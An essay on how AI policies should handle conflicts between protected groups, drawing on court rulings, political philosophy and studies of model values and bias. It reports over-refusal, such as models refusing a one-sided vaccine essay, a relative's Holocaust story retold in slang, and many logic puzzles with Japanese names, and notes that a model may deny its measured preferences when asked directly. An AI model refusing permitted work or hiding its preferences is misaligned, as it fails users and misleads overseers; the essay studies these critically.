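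Experts who dissent from the consensus have a stronger claim to an AI's help than to its endorsement. If a young doctor with an unpopular theory about an illness asks an assistant to check her statistics, find earlier studies or improve a grant application, it should work as hard as it would for her head of department. It can also explain why most of her colleagues think she is wrong and suggest an experiment that would test her theory.

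## What happens when protecting one group burdens another?

Protecting one group often burdens another. If the law requires every business to provide its services to gay customers, for example, some religious owners must act against their conscience or give up part of their trade. Courts have decided several such conflicts, and developers who write rules for AI systems face similar ones.

### Cakes and wedding websites

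In May 2014 Gareth Lee, a gay man in Belfast, ordered a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage" from Ashers, a bakery that advertised custom designs. The owners, the McArthurs, are Christians who believe that only a man and a woman can marry. Mrs McArthur took the order, but phoned a few days later to say that the bakery couldn't print the slogan. Lee got his money back and bought a similar cake elsewhere in time for his party. He then sued for discrimination based on sexual orientation, religious belief and political opinion. Unlike Britain's Equality Act, Northern Ireland's law names political opinion as a protected ground.

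Lee won in the lower courts, but the UK Supreme Court ruled against him in *Lee v Ashers Baking Company Ltd and others* (2018). Lady Hale, with whom the other four judges agreed, found that the owners objected to "the message, not the messenger". They would have sold Lee a cake without the slogan, and would have refused the slogan to a heterosexual customer. She was less sure about discrimination based on political opinion, because Lee plainly held the opinion he wanted on the cake. Even so, she held that the law shouldn't make people express a message they deeply disagree with without a good justification, and she found none.

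House, in *Bakery's refusal to supply cake with messages supporting gay marriage not discriminatory*, finds the distinction between objecting to a message and objecting to a customer problematic, because LGBT advocates see their demand for equal rights as inseparable from who they are. Lady Hale rightly answered that people of every orientation support gay marriage. Even so, gay customers will meet such refusals more often than anyone else.

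Lorie Smith, a web designer in Colorado, wanted to start making wedding websites but feared that the state's anti-discrimination law would force her to make them for same-sex couples, so she sued before making any. She and the state agreed that she would gladly work for gay clients on other projects, that each wedding site would include her own words and artwork, and that many other companies design websites. Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023) that the sites would be "pure speech", which Colorado could not compel. A lower court had reasoned that if Smith refused gay couples, they couldn't get her designs anywhere else. The majority replied that everyone's voice is unique, so this reasoning would let a state compel anyone to speak.

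Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Court had, for the first time, given a business open to the public a constitutional right to refuse to serve members of a protected group. *Cleaning the Mess of 303 Creative v. Elenis* (Barak-Corren, 2024) criticises both opinions and notes that they disagreed over whether the case involved speech or conduct. The reach of the ruling is unclear. Colorado's attorney general warned that all kinds of businesses would now claim a right to turn customers away (Howe, 2023, *Supreme Court rules website designer can decline to create same-sex wedding websites*). *We Do No Such Thing* argues that the decision is narrow and should have little effect on anti-discrimination laws.

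Smith's case is harder than Lee's because it is less clear whether she objects to the message or to the customers. Ashers would have refused to print Lee's slogan for anyone, but Smith would make a page for an opposite-sex couple and refuse to make the same page for a same-sex couple, even if only the names were changed.

Both rulings protect people from having to say what they don't believe. That gives an assistant little reason to refuse either side, because the same model can write Lee's slogan and a Christian's reply to it. A bakery that uses an assistant to take orders is different because its owners do have a conscience. The assistant can tell customers at once which slogans the bakery won't ice, so they can go elsewhere before paying. It should still sell Lee any other cake on the same terms as everyone else.

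### Sex and gender identity

The Scottish government set targets for the number of women on public boards. Its guidance counted trans women with a gender recognition certificate, which changes a person's legal gender. For Women Scotland, a feminist organisation, challenged the guidance. In *For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that "man", "woman" and "sex" in the Equality Act refer to biological sex, so the guidance was wrong.

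The judges reasoned that the Act's rules on pregnancy make sense only if "woman" has a biological meaning, and that the word had to mean the same thing throughout. If a gender recognition certificate changed someone's sex under the Act, trans people who had one would have more rights than those who didn't, but a leisure centre couldn't tell them apart because it isn't allowed to ask. Lesbians would also find it harder to form lesbian-only associations. Trans people keep their protection against discrimination for gender reassignment, and a trans woman can still claim sex discrimination if someone treats her badly because they perceive her as a woman.

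The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, then rewrote its code for service providers. The new code took effect on 5 August 2026 and requires people to use single-sex toilets, changing rooms and refuges according to their birth sex (Fox, *Single-sex spaces code comes in force more than year after Supreme Court*, 2026). A provider must first justify having a single-sex service by weighing its benefits against the effect on the people it excludes (Mondaq, *The New EHRC Code Of Practice For Service Providers*, 2026). Under the code, leaving a trans person with no service they may use would be "very unlikely to be proportionate", so it suggests lockable unisex cubicles. GCN's *UK guidance on single-sex spaces takes effect prompting legal challenge* (2026) reports that campaigners think these "third spaces" turn trans people into a separate category, and that the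 Good Law Project, a campaign group, is backing a court challenge. One London council might refuse to implement the code if it is advised that refusing is lawful (The Week, *New guidance on single-sex spaces in the UK*).

When a gym owner asks about changing rooms, an assistant should report all this, including the challenge. But it shouldn't apply the ruling to every conversation, because the judges were interpreting one statute. They didn't decide what a user should call his trans sister. Similarly, the judges in Maya Forstater's case didn't decide that her belief was true.

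### Antisemitism and speech about Israel

In 2016 the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted a working definition of antisemitism with eleven examples. Seven of them concern Israel, including "claiming that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavor". The IHRA also states that criticism of Israel similar to criticism of any other country is not antisemitic, and that readers should consider the context.

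Supporters of the definition point out that people who hate Jews often say "Zionists" when they mean Jews, so a rule against open hatred would miss much of the abuse. Critics think its examples make it too easy to punish political opinions. One critic is Kenneth Stern, an American lawyer who led the drafting of the text the definition is based on. He wanted to help researchers count antisemitic incidents, and he opposes the definition's use as a speech code at universities.

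Texas used the definition this way in 2024, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's public universities to write it into their speech policies. Student groups sued, and Robert Pitman, a federal judge, found early in the case that this was probably viewpoint discrimination. The European Court of Human Rights had considered a related conflict in *Baldassi v. France* (2020). French judges had convicted eleven activists of inciting discrimination for urging supermarket customers not to buy Israeli goods. The Court ruled for the activists because a call for a boycott is political speech and the French judges hadn't shown that this one crossed into hatred or violence.

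The usual description of the dispute leaves out that Palestinians also have a claim to protection. If a website's filter treated the IHRA examples as a list of banned statements, it could delete a comment by a Palestinian woman who calls Israel racist because her grandparents lost their home in 1948, as well as comments by anti-Zionist Jews. An assistant should help the woman write about her family and refuse to help someone else write that Zionists control the banks, which is an old lie about Jews with "Zionists" substituted for "Jews". If a user asks whether anti-Zionism is antisemitic, the assistant can explain why people, including many Jews, disagree.

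### Minorities within minorities

Protecting a group can also burden some of its own members. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that most cultures try to control women, largely at home, where outsiders rarely see it. If a state gives special rights to a group that is more sexist than the society around it, this may strengthen the men who run the group. Okin thought that women in such a group might be better off if their culture changed or even died out. She argued that governments negotiating a group's rights should at least hear from its women, especially the younger ones, because older women often help to enforce the customs. Her critics replied that she underestimated how much minority cultures vary and how many women value their traditions.

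Will Kymlicka had tried to avoid this problem in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He distinguished external protections, which shield a group from the decisions of the larger society, from internal restrictions, which let a group limit its own members' freedom. A law that stops outsiders from buying up a tribe's land is an external protection, while a power to punish members who leave the faith is an internal restriction. Kymlicka would grant minorities many protections against outsiders but generally not the power to restrict their members. Okin objected that he looked mainly at formal rules, when a father can keep his daughter at home while her brothers study without any legal power to do so.

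A rule that protects a minority can also burden some of its members. The Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, granted membership to the children of men who married outside the tribe but not to those of women who did. Julia Martinez, whose children were excluded, sued the tribe. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that federal courts couldn't hear her claim, partly to protect the tribe's power to govern itself. The ruling left her with no federal remedy against the tribe.

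The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would mostly not interfere with groups whose members are free to leave. Okin replied that girls often have the least education and money, and so the least chance of leaving. They also need to know what life outside the group is like, which an assistant can tell them.

A public chatbot can fully answer both an elder who asks what his sect teaches about marriage and a young woman from the same sect who wants to get out of an engagement. The elder can expect the chatbot to describe his faith fairly, but not to give her the advice he would give, because that would turn his protection from outsiders into power over her. The chatbot also shouldn't assume that she wants to leave the sect, since many people reject one rule of their community and want to stay.

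The problem is harder if the sect's leaders set up the assistant. OpenAI ranks a developer's instructions above a user's, so leaders using its models could tell the assistant not to discuss broken engagements. Anthropic lets businesses restrict what Claude talks about, but doesn't let them turn it against users. Whatever its instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information if someone's life is at risk. That is a sensible minimum for any community's assistant, because leaders can decide what their tool discusses but shouldn't be able to use it to hide a member's other options from her.

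### Four ways to settle a conflict

A developer could rank groups in advance, so that religion, say, always gives way to race. Meta does something similar when it lets users argue for keeping gay people out of certain jobs as long as the argument is religious. A ranking is quick and predictable, but it ignores how much each side stands to lose, so a trivial benefit to a higher-ranked group would outweigh a serious harm to a lower-ranked one. It also can't help someone who belongs to both groups, such as a gay Muslim. The UK Supreme Court warned that the equality commission that had supported Lee must not give the impression of favouring one protected characteristic over others.

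The proportionality test considers what each side stands to lose. Its final step is its weakness, because someone has to compare unlike things, such as a baker's conscience and a customer's dignity. Members of Meta's Oversight Board applied this test to the same two posts about migrants and still disagreed.

Another method is to exempt the objector and provide the service another way. Lee got his cake this way, and it often gives everyone most of what they want. But it fails in a village with only one baker, and some people find the alternative humiliating, as campaigners say of third spaces. It can also be expensive. Fox cites estimates that the new code could affect nearly 13,000 toilets and cost public bodies £14.2 million a year in building work. An employer may also have good reasons to refuse an exemption. Lillian Ladele, a London registrar, would not register civil partnerships because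 of her Christian faith. Her council could have given the work to her colleagues, but it disciplined her because it wanted every registrar to serve everyone. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights found that this did not violate her rights. A user refused by one chatbot can try another, but that helps only as long as their rules differ.

Finally, a developer can let each user choose. This works well for a Muslim who wants recipes without pork, because nobody else has to use them. It fails when the choice affects other people, as when a website's owner chooses what its filter deletes. It also fails when a parent, employer or school makes the choice for the person who uses the system.

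### A school, a tutor and a pupil

Suppose a private religious secondary school gives its pupils an AI tutor and instructs it never to discuss same-sex relationships. A 15-year-old tells the tutor that she has fallen in love with a girl in her class, and asks whether something is wrong with her. Local law may partly determine what the tutor should do, but a developer can also apply the proportionality test to the school's rule.

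The rule needs a legitimate aim. The school wants to pass on its faith, and parents may have chosen it for that reason. Human rights treaties recognise parents' right to have their children educated in line with their convictions, so this aim is legitimate. Making gay pupils ashamed or teaching them falsehoods would not be a legitimate aim. If the school had told the tutor to call homosexuality an illness, that instruction would fail this requirement.

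The rule must also serve its aim. It does when the tutor helps with an essay about marriage, because a tutor that spoke freely might contradict the teachers. It serves that aim much less when the girl asks a private question, because the tutor's silence won't teach her the school's faith, and she can ask another chatbot within a minute. But judges usually require only a reasonable connection between a rule and its aim, so the school's rule probably meets that standard.

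The total ban fails the next step, necessity, because a milder rule would serve the school's aim about as well. Under a total ban, the tutor might change the subject or pretend not to understand. Under a milder rule, it could tell her that the school has asked it not to discuss this and give her the details of a counsellor and an outside helpline, without weakening the school's teaching. The tutor could also set out the faith's view and explain why many people disagree, but the school could fairly reply that this serves its aim less well, so the necessity step doesn't require it.

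That leaves the milder rule, whose benefits must outweigh its harms. The school keeps control over what its tutor teaches. The girl loses a conversation she could have elsewhere, but she asked whether something was wrong with her, and she may take a polite refusal as a yes. That risk is serious, since about one in five LGBTQ+ students in a 2023 CDC survey of American high schools said they had attempted suicide in the past year. On balance, before the tutor refers her to someone else, it should tell her in one sentence that doctors do not consider her feelings an illness. If she says she might hurt herself, it should give her emergency help whatever the school has told it. If teachers can read the conversation, it should warn her before she says more.

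People who care more about religious schooling may want to leave out the sentence about illness, and people who care more about the girl may want the tutor to talk to her for as long as she likes. The test can't settle that disagreement, but it rules out the total ban without requiring anyone to decide whether her school is right about marriage.

### Conflicts within the written policies

Developers ask a model to respect many values at once, so their own policies contain similar conflicts. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for these conflicts by drawing 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations. Three models then wrote requests that force a choice between the two values in a pair, along with versions in which the user strongly favors one. In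 one of these versions, a user wants an exciting story about 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson. The models produced more than 410,000 requests, about 300,000 of them clearly distinct.

Twelve models answered the requests, five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers for each of the two values, from extreme opposition (0) to extreme support (6), and placed the models' answers on it. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. Disagreement is surely much rarer in ordinary use, because these requests were meant to be difficult.

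Zhang and colleagues then had three models judge the OpenAI models' answers against the Model Spec, the only detailed policy published at the time. In 1.1% of a random sample of requests, all five OpenAI models broke the rules or came close enough to leave the judges unsure. Among requests where the five models disagreed strongly, the figure was 5.1%. When very different answers to a request all fail, there may be no answer that complies with the rules.

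Contradictions in the Spec caused some of the trouble. Under the Spec, the assistant should assume that users mean well but also withhold dangerous information, so it can violate the Spec whether it answers or refuses a question with both innocent and harmful uses. In another case, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues see a conflict between accuracy and the Spec's promise that no topic is off limits. They also suggest that vaccine safety has become contested, but that is a poor reason to write the essay because the evidence hasn't changed. A better reason is that the user openly asked for one side.

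The judges agreed with each other only 68% to 77% of the time, and two of their disagreements concern protected groups. In one, a parent wanted a science curriculum that would prepare homeschooled children for college but leave out evolution and climate change, which conflict with the family's beliefs. One judge accepted the resulting outline because it contained nothing false, while another failed it for omitting well-established science. The assistant could have met both concerns by writing the outline and warning the parent that college biology courses often assume some knowledge of evolution. The parent would then at least know what the children, a minority within this minority, were missing.

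In the other case, someone wanted to retell their great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis, to share with friends. The model refused on the grounds that this would disrespect the story. One judge approved of the refusal, while another thought the user was entitled to adapt a text that belonged to the family. The second view seems better, because a rule meant to protect the memory of Jewish victims shouldn't stop a survivor's descendant from passing it on.

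These are single examples, and the study gives no rate of disagreement for any protected group. Its eight request topics include politics, mental illness and chemical weapons, but not race, religion or sexuality. Models from the same company often gave "social equity and justice" different weight, so minority users can't tell from the company's name how a model will treat them. The models are old, and some of them wrote the requests, answered them and judged the answers. A developer could repeat the study with pairs of values that can set protected groups against each other, such as religious freedom and equal treatment of gay people, and have people from both groups judge the answers.

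## When does selective protection become an imposition by a majority or an elite?

Whoever writes a list of protected groups decides which differences between people count, and may be enforcing their own values while appearing only to prevent harm. A company whose staff care about caste but not about accents will write a rule to protect Dalits but none to protect a Glaswegian whom interviewers mock for his speech. A developer that invites two protected groups to judge its model's answers makes the same kind of decision when it chooses which groups to invite.

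A list of whom to protect can fairly be called an imposition when the people it binds, or the people it protects, had no say in it and get no reason they could check. The values behind the list can't be enough to make it one, because everyone who writes a rule has values. A list can become an imposition in at least four ways.

### How a list comes to carry its writers' values

A majority may protect only the minorities it already likes. During Prohibition, Congress let churches and synagogues use wine in their services. Oregon made no such exception for peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus that members of the Native American Church take as a sacrament. The state refused unemployment benefits to two members whose employer had fired them for taking peyote, and the US Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990). Justice Scalia admitted that leaving exemptions to legislators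 would put uncommon religious practices at a disadvantage, and called this an "unavoidable consequence of democratic government". Congress did protect the ceremonial use of peyote in 1994, but the worshippers had to persuade a majority first. Human raters could easily make the same distinction without noticing, by approving an answer about communion wine and marking down one about peyote.

Advocates may also speak for a group whose members disagree with them. This is one form of what the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò calls elite capture. The Raven's *Power to the People*, a review of his book, explains that elites control resources and institutions, so they can decide which behaviour gets rewarded without changing anyone's mind. Táíwò doesn't blame identity politics itself, which he traces to a group of Black feminists in 1970s Boston. Jacobin's *Did Elites Really Take Over Identity Politics?*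 (2022) asks whether identity politics belonged to elites all along. On either account, a developer that consults its own Black or gay engineers will mostly hear from well-paid graduates.

Surveys can reveal gaps between a group's members and the people who speak for it. Some American universities and companies adopted "Latinx" as a gender-neutral word for Latinos. When the Pew Research Center asked Hispanic adults about it in 2023, 4% used it for themselves, and three quarters of those who had heard of it thought people shouldn't use it for Hispanics in general. Conservative leaders can differ just as much from their members. American Catholic bishops fought a federal rule that made employers' health insurance cover contraception, but in 2016 Pew found that only 8% of American Catholics considered contraception morally wrong. The bishops could reply that doctrine isn't decided by vote, and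 that a Catholic who uses contraception may still object to making a Catholic charity pay for it. Still, a developer who asked only the bishops what Catholics believe would get a misleading answer.

The meaning of harm can expand after a rule is in place. In *Concept Creep*, the psychologist Nick Haslam (2016) argues that concepts such as bullying, trauma and prejudice have spread "horizontally" to new kinds of experience and "vertically" to milder ones. For example, the American Psychiatric Association's 1980 manual required a traumatic event to be outside the range of usual human experience, but the 1994 edition dropped that condition. A ban on "demeaning" language could expand in the same way, without anyone editing it, if a developer's newer raters read the word more broadly than earlier raters did.

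Haslam attributes the expansion to "a liberal moral agenda" and calls its implications ambivalent, in an abstract that Haidt (2016) reprinted in *The Most Dangerous Creep On Campus*. But *Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right* found a similar expansion in concepts that matter more to conservatives.

Disputed legal definitions of harm also come from both political sides. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Hate speech laws threaten free speech, says new IEA paper* argues that a wider definition of harm has made peaceful political expression a crime. Critics of such laws often cite Päivi Räsänen, a Finnish politician prosecuted for what she said and wrote about homosexuality. In March 2026, Finland's Supreme Court upheld her acquittal over a tweet but convicted her over a pamphlet, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Why Hate Speech Laws Backfire*. The organisation supported her defence,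 so its account is partisan. In Florida, conservatives widened the definition of discrimination. A 2022 law made it discriminatory for employers to require staff to attend training that promoted the idea that people should feel guilt for what others of their race did in the past. A federal appeals court kept that part of the law blocked in 2024 because it penalised particular viewpoints.

A new government can also change which groups are protected. On his first day in office in 2021, President Biden ordered federal agencies to treat discrimination based on sexual orientation or gender identity as sex discrimination. President Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term in 2025 and told agencies to recognise only two sexes. Later that year, he set rules for the AI models that agencies buy in Executive Order 14319. An assistant that took its protected groups from federal policy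 would have started protecting transgender users in 2021 and stopped in 2025.

### Do models rank groups by themselves?

A model may favour some groups even if nobody has listed groups for it to favour. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences by describing two states of the world and asking the model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders, since the order can affect the answer. They then converted the choices into utilities, numbers that predict how often a model will prefer one outcome to another.

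To compare lives in different countries, they fitted a curve for each country:

utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

The numbers a and b vary by country, and because of the logarithm, each extra life adds less utility than the one before. An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. In a hypothetical case where a is 1 and b is 0 for American lives, and one Japanese life has a utility of 2.3, the rate is about ten American lives to one Japanese life, because ln(10) is about 2.3.

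Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model also ranked American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. They note that the model may deny these preferences if asked outright, and they describe the results as deeply ingrained biases.

Similar tests have since covered other groups and newer models. Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous researcher published in the opinionated American outlet Pirate Wires, reported that most models ranked the lives of environmentalists and socialists above those of capitalists. If assistants treated their users according to this ranking, that would be strong evidence of a hidden list that favours the left.

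There are good reasons to doubt that they do. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. It ranked the countries when given a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "No preference" for every pair when given a five-point scale. They didn't calculate exchange rates, so this isn't an exact repeat of the original test, but it suggests that forcing a choice produced much of the pattern.

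A defender of the original result could reply that a biased model would also answer "No preference" if it had been trained to give the polite answer. People who deny a prejudice sometimes reveal it when they have to choose. But the forced question makes even a model with no preference pick a letter. Its wording is also strange, because it is about which state of the world the model prefers and doesn't mention that choosing one group means letting the other die.

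The size of the exchange rates also depends on the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, asking the question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed, so models consistently ranked saving a life above receiving money. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Rankings of lives in different regions were among the least stable. A claim that a model values one nationality ten times as much as another therefore needs to specify the task, and may not hold for any other.

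Even the direction of a bias can depend on how one asks. In an earlier study, GPT-4's ratings of moral dilemmas differed by 4.65 points depending on whether the victim was a woman or a man, but it showed no gender difference when asked openly to rank the harms. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) repeated the dilemmas with other models and found differences of only 0.00 to 0.88. But when asked openly, two of those models mostly answered that harassing a woman is worse than harassing a man.

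Decisions about individual people are better evidence than hypothetical rescues because assistants actually make them. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a person's race and gender to a scenario made GPT-4.1's decisions systematically more favourable to some groups. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) found that swapping the genders in a dilemma barely altered a model's overall ranking of values but reversed some decisions, mostly where the model had no clear initial preference. An audit of general values alone would have missed those reversals.

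### Whose judgement do the raters supply?

Some of these differences may come from the people who label training data. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) asked Americans of different races, genders and politics to rate how toxic posts were. More conservative raters were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic, and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared Black raters, LGBTQ raters and raters who belonged to neither group, and found that raters' identity significantly affected how they labelled comments about identity.

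A classifier can enforce the judgements of the people who labelled its training data. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets labelled tweets by African Americans as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Nobody had written a rule against Black users, but the raters probably misread a dialect they didn't speak, and the classifiers reproduced their mistake.

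Liberal raters may be biased too. If a company replaced all its conservative raters with liberal ones, the classifier would probably flag more anti-Black abuse, but it might also flag more ordinary conservative opinion. Averaging the two groups' ratings doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how many of each the company hires. A developer can at least publish who its raters were and how often they disagreed. It can also give more weight to raters who know the dialect or slur in question, a choice based more on competence than on politics.

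Neuman (2026) warns in *Justice After Identity* that this kind of imposition can be hard to see in a model that sounds fair to everyone. A model that always talks about inclusion, tolerance and reducing harm may have learned impartial principles or the professional manners of universities and technology companies. Those manners may be worth defending, but calling them unbiased makes one group's morality the standard for judging everyone else's.

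### Four tests

Suppose an assistant writes mild jokes about men more readily than mild jokes about women. Its developer says this protects women, and a critic says it enforces the tastes of the developer's staff. Four tests would help settle who is right.

The simplest is to swap the groups and count. A tester sends 400 different requests for jokes about men and 400 similar requests about women. The assistant refuses 12% of the requests about men, which is 48, and 18% of those about women, which is 72. The gap is 6 percentage points, and its standard error is:

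√(0.12 × 0.88 / 400 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 400) ≈ 0.025

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 5 points either way, so the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 11 points. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be trivial or nearly twice what the tester measured. With only 100 requests per group, the interval would run from about −4 to 16 points, and the tester couldn't rule out that the assistant treats men and women alike.

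The requests have to differ, because sending one request 400 times shows only how the assistant handles that request. Testers also need to be careful when they compare many groups, because ten groups make 45 pairs, and about two of those pairs would show a gap this clear by chance even if the assistant treated everyone the same.

Some differences in how models treat groups are too large to be due to chance. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles about people with names from seven nationality groups. One small model, DeepSeek-R1:7b, refused 46% of the puzzles with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese names. It is hard to imagine anyone writing a policy to produce this result.

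Neuman proposes two variations that could show why a gap exists, though he reports no results from them. In the first, a tester describes invented peoples, such as the Orins and the Belans, and gives one of them the same disadvantages as a real group. If the model protects the real group but not its invented counterpart, it is reacting to a familiar name. In the second, the tester reverses the usual positions, making a historically dominant group the poorer one, and checks whether the model's answers change accordingly.

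Another test is to ask the group's own members. If a rule is meant to protect women, for example, the developer should ask a random sample of women, not just women's organisations, about the actual rule. "Should a chatbot refuse to write a mild joke about women?" will get more useful answers than "Should AI respect women?" If most women found the refusals patronising, the developer could no longer claim to be acting on their behalf. A general survey won't work for a very small group, such as a sect of 300, so the developer would have to approach members and former members directly and in private.

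Whoever writes the rule should also ask whether they would accept it if their opponents were in charge. Marcuse's plan to withdraw tolerance from the right fails this test, because he would never have let conservatives do the same to the left. "Protect the groups that our staff consider vulnerable" fails too, since few people would trust their opponents' staff to decide who is vulnerable. "Protect the groups that suffer the most violence per head, according to independent counts" is more likely to pass, because the counts wouldn't depend on who was in charge. Opponents could still argue about who should do the counting.

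Finally, the developer should state publicly what harm the rule addresses, who suffers it and what evidence shows that the rule reduces it. A reason like "to be respectful" doesn't explain why jokes about men are treated differently. Facebook had a defensible reason in 2020 for looking first for abuse of Black people, but it left the change out of its written policy, so users had to learn of it from a newspaper. Stating a reason also makes concept creep easier to notice, because anyone can check whether a new refusal prevents the harm that justified the old ones.

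### When unequal histories justify unequal rules

A rule can fail the swap test and still be fair. The best argument for asymmetric protection is that the same words can affect people differently. Princeton and Yale didn't admit women as undergraduates until 1969, so a joke that women can't do maths recalls an exclusion that some women still remember, while a joke that men can't cook has no comparable history. *Hate Speech*, a book on the psychology of the subject, focuses on attacks on identities that a society's dominant groups devalue, where violence and discrimination are likely to follow. Neuman is mainly interested in impartiality, but he accepts that telling someone to forget race may amount to telling her to forget what racism has done to her.

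To justify an unequal rule, a developer needs evidence that the protected group suffers more today from the harm the rule is meant to prevent, that the conduct the rule restricts contributes to that harm, and that an equal rule wouldn't work as well. A history of persecution isn't enough, because almost every group can point to some, and a group that was weak a century ago may now run the government.

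Crime figures can help show that a group is being harmed now. Jews are about 2% of the American population, but anti-Jewish incidents made up roughly two thirds of the religious hate crimes that the FBI recorded in 2023. Police records miss many crimes, and some groups report a larger share of them than others, but differences in reporting alone are unlikely to explain such a large disparity.

It is harder to show that speech contributes to the harm. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021) found that attacks on refugees in Germany rose with anti-refugee posts on Facebook, especially in towns where more people used the site. The link largely disappeared during local internet outages, which suggests that the posts made a difference. Meta bans only the worst verbal attacks on refugees, and this finding is a good reason to protect them more strongly. It is a weaker reason to restrict what an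 assistant writes in a private chat, because those words may never reach many people.

Some of the evidence on jokes about women comes from experiments that Thomas Ford and colleagues published in 2008. After exposure to sexist humour, men who already held hostile attitudes towards women, but not other men, were willing to give less money to a women's organisation. This gives a developer some reason to refuse sexist jokes, but the experiments didn't test jokes about men and don't show that an assistant should treat the sexes differently. A rule against demeaning jokes about women only is hard to defend here, because refusing such jokes about either sex would protect women just as well.

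Unequal treatment is easier to justify when an equal rule would leave the harm in place. Blind users, for example, need image descriptions that sighted users don't. Similarly, a filter that handles African American English poorly won't improve if the developer spends the same effort on every dialect. In cases like these, the extra help places little burden on other people, and the developer can stop providing it once tests show that the gap has closed.

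### Is it neutral to list nobody?

A developer might hope to avoid the dispute by naming no groups, and France has tried something similar. French law generally forbids collecting data on people's race or ethnic origin, and in 2007 the Constitutional Council struck down a proposal to allow more collection for research on discrimination. Supporters of the ban think the state should treat people as citizens rather than as members of races, and many remember that the Vichy government kept files on Jews.

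Employers still noticed differences. In 2009 Claire Adida, David Laitin and Marie-Anne Valfort sent out matched job applications from two fictional French women of Senegalese origin, Marie Diouf and Khadija Diouf. The applications indicated that Marie was Catholic and Khadija was Muslim. Employers were about 2.5 times as likely to invite Marie to an interview.

Models can also distinguish between groups without a written list. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) examined when models decline to judge how reliable a person is. It concludes that models learn to treat certain words as sensitive, rather than the categories those words describe. The reasons the models gave mentioned "Black" and "Asian" as identities, but never "French" or "Indigenous". Yet one model declined very often when the person was Indigenous. If a developer leaves such habits alone,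 its training data and raters determine which groups the model protects, and users have even less chance of contesting that than a published list.

Listing no protected groups is therefore an imposition if the developer knows, or could easily find out, that its model treats some people worse. It is much easier to defend if the rules are symmetric and the developer regularly checks how they work for different groups. Adida and her colleagues could find the discrimination only by deciding in advance to compare Catholics with Muslims. A developer can likewise leave groups out of its rules, but it has to name them in its tests and should let outsiders add groups its staff missed.
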